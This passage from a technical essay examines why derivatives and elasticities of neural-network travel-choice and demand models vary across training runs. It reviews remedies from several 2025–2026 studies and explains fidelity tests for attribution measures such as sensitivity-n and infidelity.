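All 14 averages are negative, as they should be, since people tend to avoid a mode that becomes slower or more expensive. But in all 14 cases the standard deviation is larger than the absolute value of the average. If the results for the public transport fare follow a bell curve, about a third of the training runs gave a positive elasticity, which would mean that higher fares attract passengers.

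The average of 100 runs is more reliable than any single run because averaging reduces the random error to a tenth of the standard deviation. For the fare, that error is about 1.0, which is small next to the average's size of 4.3. For the walk to and from the car, it is 0.38, almost as large as the average, so the sign is uncertain even after 100 trainings. Averaging also can't remove an error that most of the networks share. When ride-hailing became more expensive, the predicted probability of walking fell, with an average elasticity of −2.4 and a random error of only 0.8, although some people who give up ride-hailing should walk instead.

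One run shows how badly a single network can behave. With the other variables at their averages, the probability of driving fell from 96.6 to 7.8 per cent as the cost of driving rose from 7 to 9 dollars. By the midpoint formula, the arc elasticity is

$$\frac{(7.8-96.6)/52.2}{(9-7)/8} = \frac{-1.70}{0.25} = -6.8.$$

Even this understates the collapse, because the midpoint formula can't give a fall of more than 200 per cent, so the elasticity for this price rise can't be below −8. Differences in logarithms give −10.0.

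The paper reports a steepest slope of about 6.5 percentage points per dollar for this run and attributes the low figure to the difference between arc and point elasticities. That can't be the reason, because a curve that falls by 88.8 points over two dollars must fall by at least 44.4 points per dollar somewhere. Perhaps the researchers calculated the derivative at too few points to include the steepest part.

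The network's accuracy did not reveal the problem. This run predicted 60.2 per cent of choices correctly on unseen data, and two others with very different curves predicted 59.5 and 58.6 per cent. In the 58.6 per cent run, the probability of driving began to rise once the cost passed 25 dollars, where the survey had few observations.

### Why slopes vary more than predictions

The same networks predicted very similar market shares across trainings. The predicted share for driving averaged 46.9 per cent, with a standard deviation of 1.8 percentage points, and the true share was 44.5 per cent.

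Slopes can vary much more than predictions because a ripple can be both small and steep. Suppose a network has learned the price formula with a ripple added:

price = 50 + 2·area + 5·rooms + sin(5·area).

The ripple never changes a price by more than 1,000 euros. For the flat of 100 square metres and 4 rooms, it lowers the price from 270,000 to about 269,500 euros. But the derivative for area is now 2 + 5·cos(5·area), which is −2.4 for this flat instead of 2. This changes the elasticity from 0.74 to −0.90 and the spread-scaled gradient from 40 to −48. Both measures now have the wrong sign, although they are as free of units as before.

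The ripples affect a comparison of two predictions much less. The rippled model predicts a price for this flat about 20,200 euros above that of the one with 90 square metres, instead of 20,000. Integrated gradients assign exactly this difference to area, because only the area changes. If several inputs change at once, the attributions still add up to the difference between the predictions, but the split between the inputs can depend on the ripples.

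### Fixing some of the coefficients

Since 2018, researchers have tried to get more plausible derivatives by restricting what the network can learn. In *DeepLogit*, Oon, Mepparambath and Feng (2025) modelled how passengers in Singapore choose between public transport routes, using smart-card records from one weekday with about 4.5 million journeys. A logit with four attributes (travel time, fare, walking time and number of transfers) predicted 75 per cent of the choices. A model that also included land use around the stations, and squares and products of the inputs, reached 78.7 per cent, and a transformer reached 83.6 per cent.

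Elasticities were calculated for 1,000 origin-destination pairs where the passenger had not taken the fastest route. The model with squares and products gave positive elasticities for travel time on journeys under 40 minutes, as if passengers preferred slower routes. The transformer gave positive elasticities for fares just above the minimum, and both models gave positive elasticities for walks under 15 minutes.

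The remedy was to fix the coefficients of the four attributes at the logit's values and let the rest of the model learn freely. This reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point for either model. The positive elasticities disappeared from the transformer, but the model with squares and products kept them for short walks, probably because it also contains the squares of the four attributes and their products with one another. It has 97 inputs and 4,478 parameters, which is exactly the number needed if those terms are included. If a route's score includes $-2.89\,w + c\,w^2$, where $w$ is the logarithm of the walking time, the slope is $-2.89 + 2cw$, so its sign can still change with $w$ when the −2.89 is fixed.

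In the restricted transformer, the four attributes affect the score only through the fixed coefficients, so the negative signs of its elasticities come from the logit. The transformer provides no new evidence for those signs.

Oon and colleagues suspect that some of the positive elasticities reflect real behaviour. Passengers may take a detour to run errands within the 45 minutes allowed for a free transfer, or walk further to reach a train instead of a bus. In that case the network has fitted the data correctly, but a planner who moved a bus stop further away would still lose passengers. Retraining the network many times would not reveal this problem, because every run would learn the same pattern.

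### Restricting which options interact

Zhou, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Alternative Graph Neural Networks*, represent modes of travel as points in a graph. The attributes of one mode can affect another mode's score only if a line connects the two. They tested this on 10,000 trips in London and a similar number in Chicago, with driving, public transport, cycling and walking as the options.

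In London, all the elasticities with respect to a mode's own time and cost were negative. But in the networks where walking time could affect the score for cycling, a longer walk made people much less likely to cycle:

| Network | Elasticity of cycling for cycling time | Elasticity of cycling for walking time | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| No modes connected | −4.82 | 0.05 | −4.77 |
| Cycling connected with walking, driving with public transport | −1.73 | −2.79 | −4.52 |
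| All modes connected | −1.13 | −2.61 | −3.74 |
| All modes connected, with learned weights | −1.38 | −3.10 | −4.48 |

Walking time and cycling time both increase with trip length, so the data provide little basis for determining which of the two discourages cycling. The sum of the two elasticities, which is the response when both times rise by one per cent, varies much less between the networks than either elasticity does. Accuracy can't show which network's split between the two times is right, because all four networks predicted between 72.2 and 73.3 per cent of the test trips correctly.

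The network without connections avoids the wrong sign because it cannot use walking time in the score for cycling. It also forces the probabilities of all other modes to change by the same percentage when one mode becomes slower, as in the multinomial logit. The graph with two pairs imposes this restriction only within each pair, when a mode outside the pair changes. For example, one per cent more driving time raises the probabilities of cycling and walking by 0.61 per cent each, and that of public transport by 0.92 per cent.

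Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their graphs do not guarantee sensible signs. The standard deviations in their tables measure differences between travellers, so they don't show how much the elasticities vary from one training run to another.

### Reporting a range of derivatives

Villarraga and Daziano (2025), in *Bayesian Deep Learning for Discrete Choice*, report a range instead of a single estimate. They add random noise to each training step and keep the networks produced during training as a sample of those that fit the data. They train a linear model first, then let the network add nonlinear effects, and a penalty can limit the size of these effects.

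They report ratios of two derivatives rather than elasticities. One such ratio is the value of time, the amount a traveller would pay to save an hour. The scale of the network's score cancels in the ratio, but the unit, dollars per hour, remains.

The test of the intervals used choices simulated from a known formula, in 100 datasets of 1,000 choices and 100 of 10,000. A 95 per cent interval should contain the true ratio in about 95 of 100 datasets.

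| Model | Intervals containing the true ratio, 1,000 choices | 10,000 choices |
|---|---|---|
| Network that starts from a linear model | 97.0% | 96.5% |
| Ordinary network | 80.8% | 93.0% |
| Logit | 74.5% | 62.3% |

The logit does worse with more data because it ignores the nonlinear effects, so its intervals become narrower around a wrong value.

On 3,277 commuting trips in New York, the restricted and ordinary networks were almost equally accurate, at 78.2 and 78.7 per cent. But the ordinary network's median value of time was negative, as if a typical commuter would pay to travel longer, while the restricted network's values were all positive. Villarraga and Daziano used the same sampling method for both, so sampling many networks wasn't enough to produce plausible values. Changing the strength of the restricted network's penalty also changed whether an hour saved was worth more in a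 car or on public transport.

### Elasticities that fit together

A network can also output elasticities directly, but they may be inconsistent with each other. Suppose the elasticity of demand for tea is −1 with respect to the price of tea and $\ln(\text{price of tea})$ with respect to the price of coffee, and both prices start at 1. If the price of tea doubles first, demand halves and the elasticity with respect to the price of coffee rises to 0.69. Doubling the price of coffee then raises demand to 0.81 of the original amount. If the price of coffee doubles first, demand doesn't change, because that elasticity is still zero. Doubling the price of tea then reduces demand to 0.5 of the original amount. The predicted demand at the same final prices therefore depends on which price changes first.

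Elasticities are integrable if demand doesn't depend on the order of the price changes. If $E_{ij}$ is the elasticity of the demand for product $i$ with respect to the price $p_j$, this requires

$$\frac{\partial E_{ij}}{\partial \log p_k} = \frac{\partial E_{ik}}{\partial \log p_j}.$$

*Integrable Elasticity via Neural Demand Potentials*, from May 2026, meets this condition by predicting the logarithm of demand and then differentiating, which works for any smooth model. The elasticities in the 2018 study also came from differentiating the networks' predictions, so they had no such contradictions, but they varied widely between training runs. Integrability makes elasticities consistent with one another, but not necessarily accurate for the market.

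The 2026 network, trained on supermarket beer sales, has further restrictions. Training penalises sharp bends in the demand curve, elasticities for a beer's own price outside the range from −5 to 0, and elasticities for another beer's price outside −1 to 1. Using five beers, its developers compared the network with separate regressions for each store and pair of products. When they refitted both on resampled weeks, the median standard deviation of the own-price elasticities was 0.25 for the network and 0.79 for the regressions. All the network's own-price elasticities were negative, which the penalty encourages. Its estimates may also vary less because it learns from more data, as it uses all the stores together, while a single regression could have as few as 30 observations.

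The two methods gave opposite signs for the effect of another beer's price in 60 per cent of cases. The median elasticity was 0.30 for the network and −0.26 for the regressions. A positive value is more plausible, since people can replace one beer with another. The network's estimates varied less here too, but that can't show which sign is right, because a model that always output 0.3 wouldn't vary at all.

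### Tests that compare measures

Other tests examine how well a measure describes the network itself, not the market. Researchers change the inputs and check which measure best predicts the resulting change in the output. The best measure depends on how they change the inputs.

A linear model shows this most clearly. Let $y = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$. Changing feature $i$ by an amount $\delta_i$ changes the output by $w_i\delta_i$, so the size of $\delta_i$ determines which measure gives the right ranking. For the flat, the effects in thousands of euros are:

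| Change to each feature | Size of the effect | Area | Rooms | Measure with the same ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of one unit | $\lvert w_i\rvert$ | 2 | 5 | Gradient |
| Noise of one per cent | $0.01\,\lvert w_i x_i\rvert$ | 2 | 0.2 | Elasticity |
| Noise of one standard deviation | $\sigma_i\lvert w_i\rvert$ | 40 | 7.5 | Spread-scaled gradient |
| Setting the feature to zero | $\lvert w_i x_i\rvert$ | 200 | 20 | Gradient times input |
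| Using the value of the 90 m² flat | $\lvert w_i(x_i-r_i)\rvert$ | 20 | 0 | Difference from a reference point |

Noise of the same size in every feature favours the gradient, but it also brings back the dependence on units, as in Labatie's measure.

Ancona and colleagues proposed a widely used test called sensitivity-n, which sets random groups of $n$ features to zero and measures the correlation between the drop in the output and the sum of the group's attributions. In a linear model, gradient times input has a correlation of 1 for every $n$. For the flat with $n = 1$, the drops are 200 and 20, and because there are only two groups, the correlation can only be 1 or −1. The gradient's correlation is −1 with area in square metres, where the gradient is (2, 5), but 1 with area in hundreds of square metres, where the gradient is (200, 5). If the test instead raised each feature by one unit,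 with area in square metres, the gradient would score 1 and gradient times input would score −1, a reversal like the one for the two investments.

### Infidelity

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, make the choice of change an explicit part of the test. Let $I$ be the random amounts by which the tester lowers the inputs, and let $\Phi$ be the explanation, with one number per input. The infidelity is the average squared error in predicting the change in output:

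$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(I^{\top}\Phi - \big(f(x) - f(x-I)\big)\big)^2\Big].$$

In a linear model the gradient has an infidelity of zero for every choice of $I$. This agrees with the table, because the formula multiplies each number in the explanation by the change in its input. Setting area to zero lowers it by 100, and 2 × 100 is gradient times input. The numbers in the explanation must therefore be in output units per input unit. Gradient times input is already in output units, so inserting it directly multiplies by the input's unit a second time. Yeh and colleagues advise comparing explanations that include this multiplication separately from those that don't.

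In nonlinear models, the best explanation depends on $I$. Setting the derivative of the infidelity with respect to $\Phi$ to zero gives

$$\Phi^{*} = \big(\mathbb{E}[I I^{\top}]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}\big[I\,\big(f(x)-f(x-I)\big)\big],$$

provided the inverse exists. These are the coefficients of a least-squares regression, without a constant, of the changes in output on the changes in input. For $y = x^2$ at $x = 3$, very small changes give $\Phi^{*} = 6$, which is the gradient. Setting $x$ to zero lowers the output by 9, so $\Phi^{*} = 9/3 = 3$. On this second test, the gradient has an infidelity of $(3\cdot 6 - 9)^2 = 81$.

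Yeh and colleagues prove that several well-known methods are each optimal for a particular kind of change to the inputs. The gradient is optimal for very small changes to one input at a time. The actual effect of removing an input is optimal when one input at a time is set to zero. If the only change moves all the inputs to a fixed reference point, every method whose attributions add up to the difference in output is optimal, including integrated gradients. The average over orders, or Shapley value, is optimal for removing random groups of inputs, with suitable probabilities for groups of different sizes.

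They also measure how much an explanation changes when the input moves slightly. A constant explanation gets a perfect score on this measure, as the model that always answers 0.3 would for beer. They therefore use it together with infidelity, and show that averaging an explanation over nearby inputs can improve both if the averaging is not too broad. In the rippled price model, averaging the derivative for area over flats from 95 to 105 square metres gives 2.02 instead of −2.4. The average is a much better guide for a buyer considering a few extra square metres, although −2.4 remains correct for a change of a few square centimetres.

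### What these tests can decide

A test can show which measure best predicts the effect of a specified change, as Rezaei Jafari and colleagues' patching experiments did for GPT-2. But the best measure can differ between tests. In Hesse and colleagues' two blurring tests, gradient times input did best on one and the plain gradient narrowly did best on the other.

Tests that set inputs to zero can also take a network far outside its training data. A network trained on real flats could give almost any price for a flat with no floor area, and a measure that predicts this price well may be a poor guide to real flats.

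None of these tests can detect that a network has learned something false. In the Singapore run where driving collapsed between 7 and 9 dollars, the gradient at 8 dollars would have an infidelity close to zero for small enough changes in cost, because it describes that network correctly. The researchers could tell that the collapse was an accident of training only because they had 99 other runs to compare it with.
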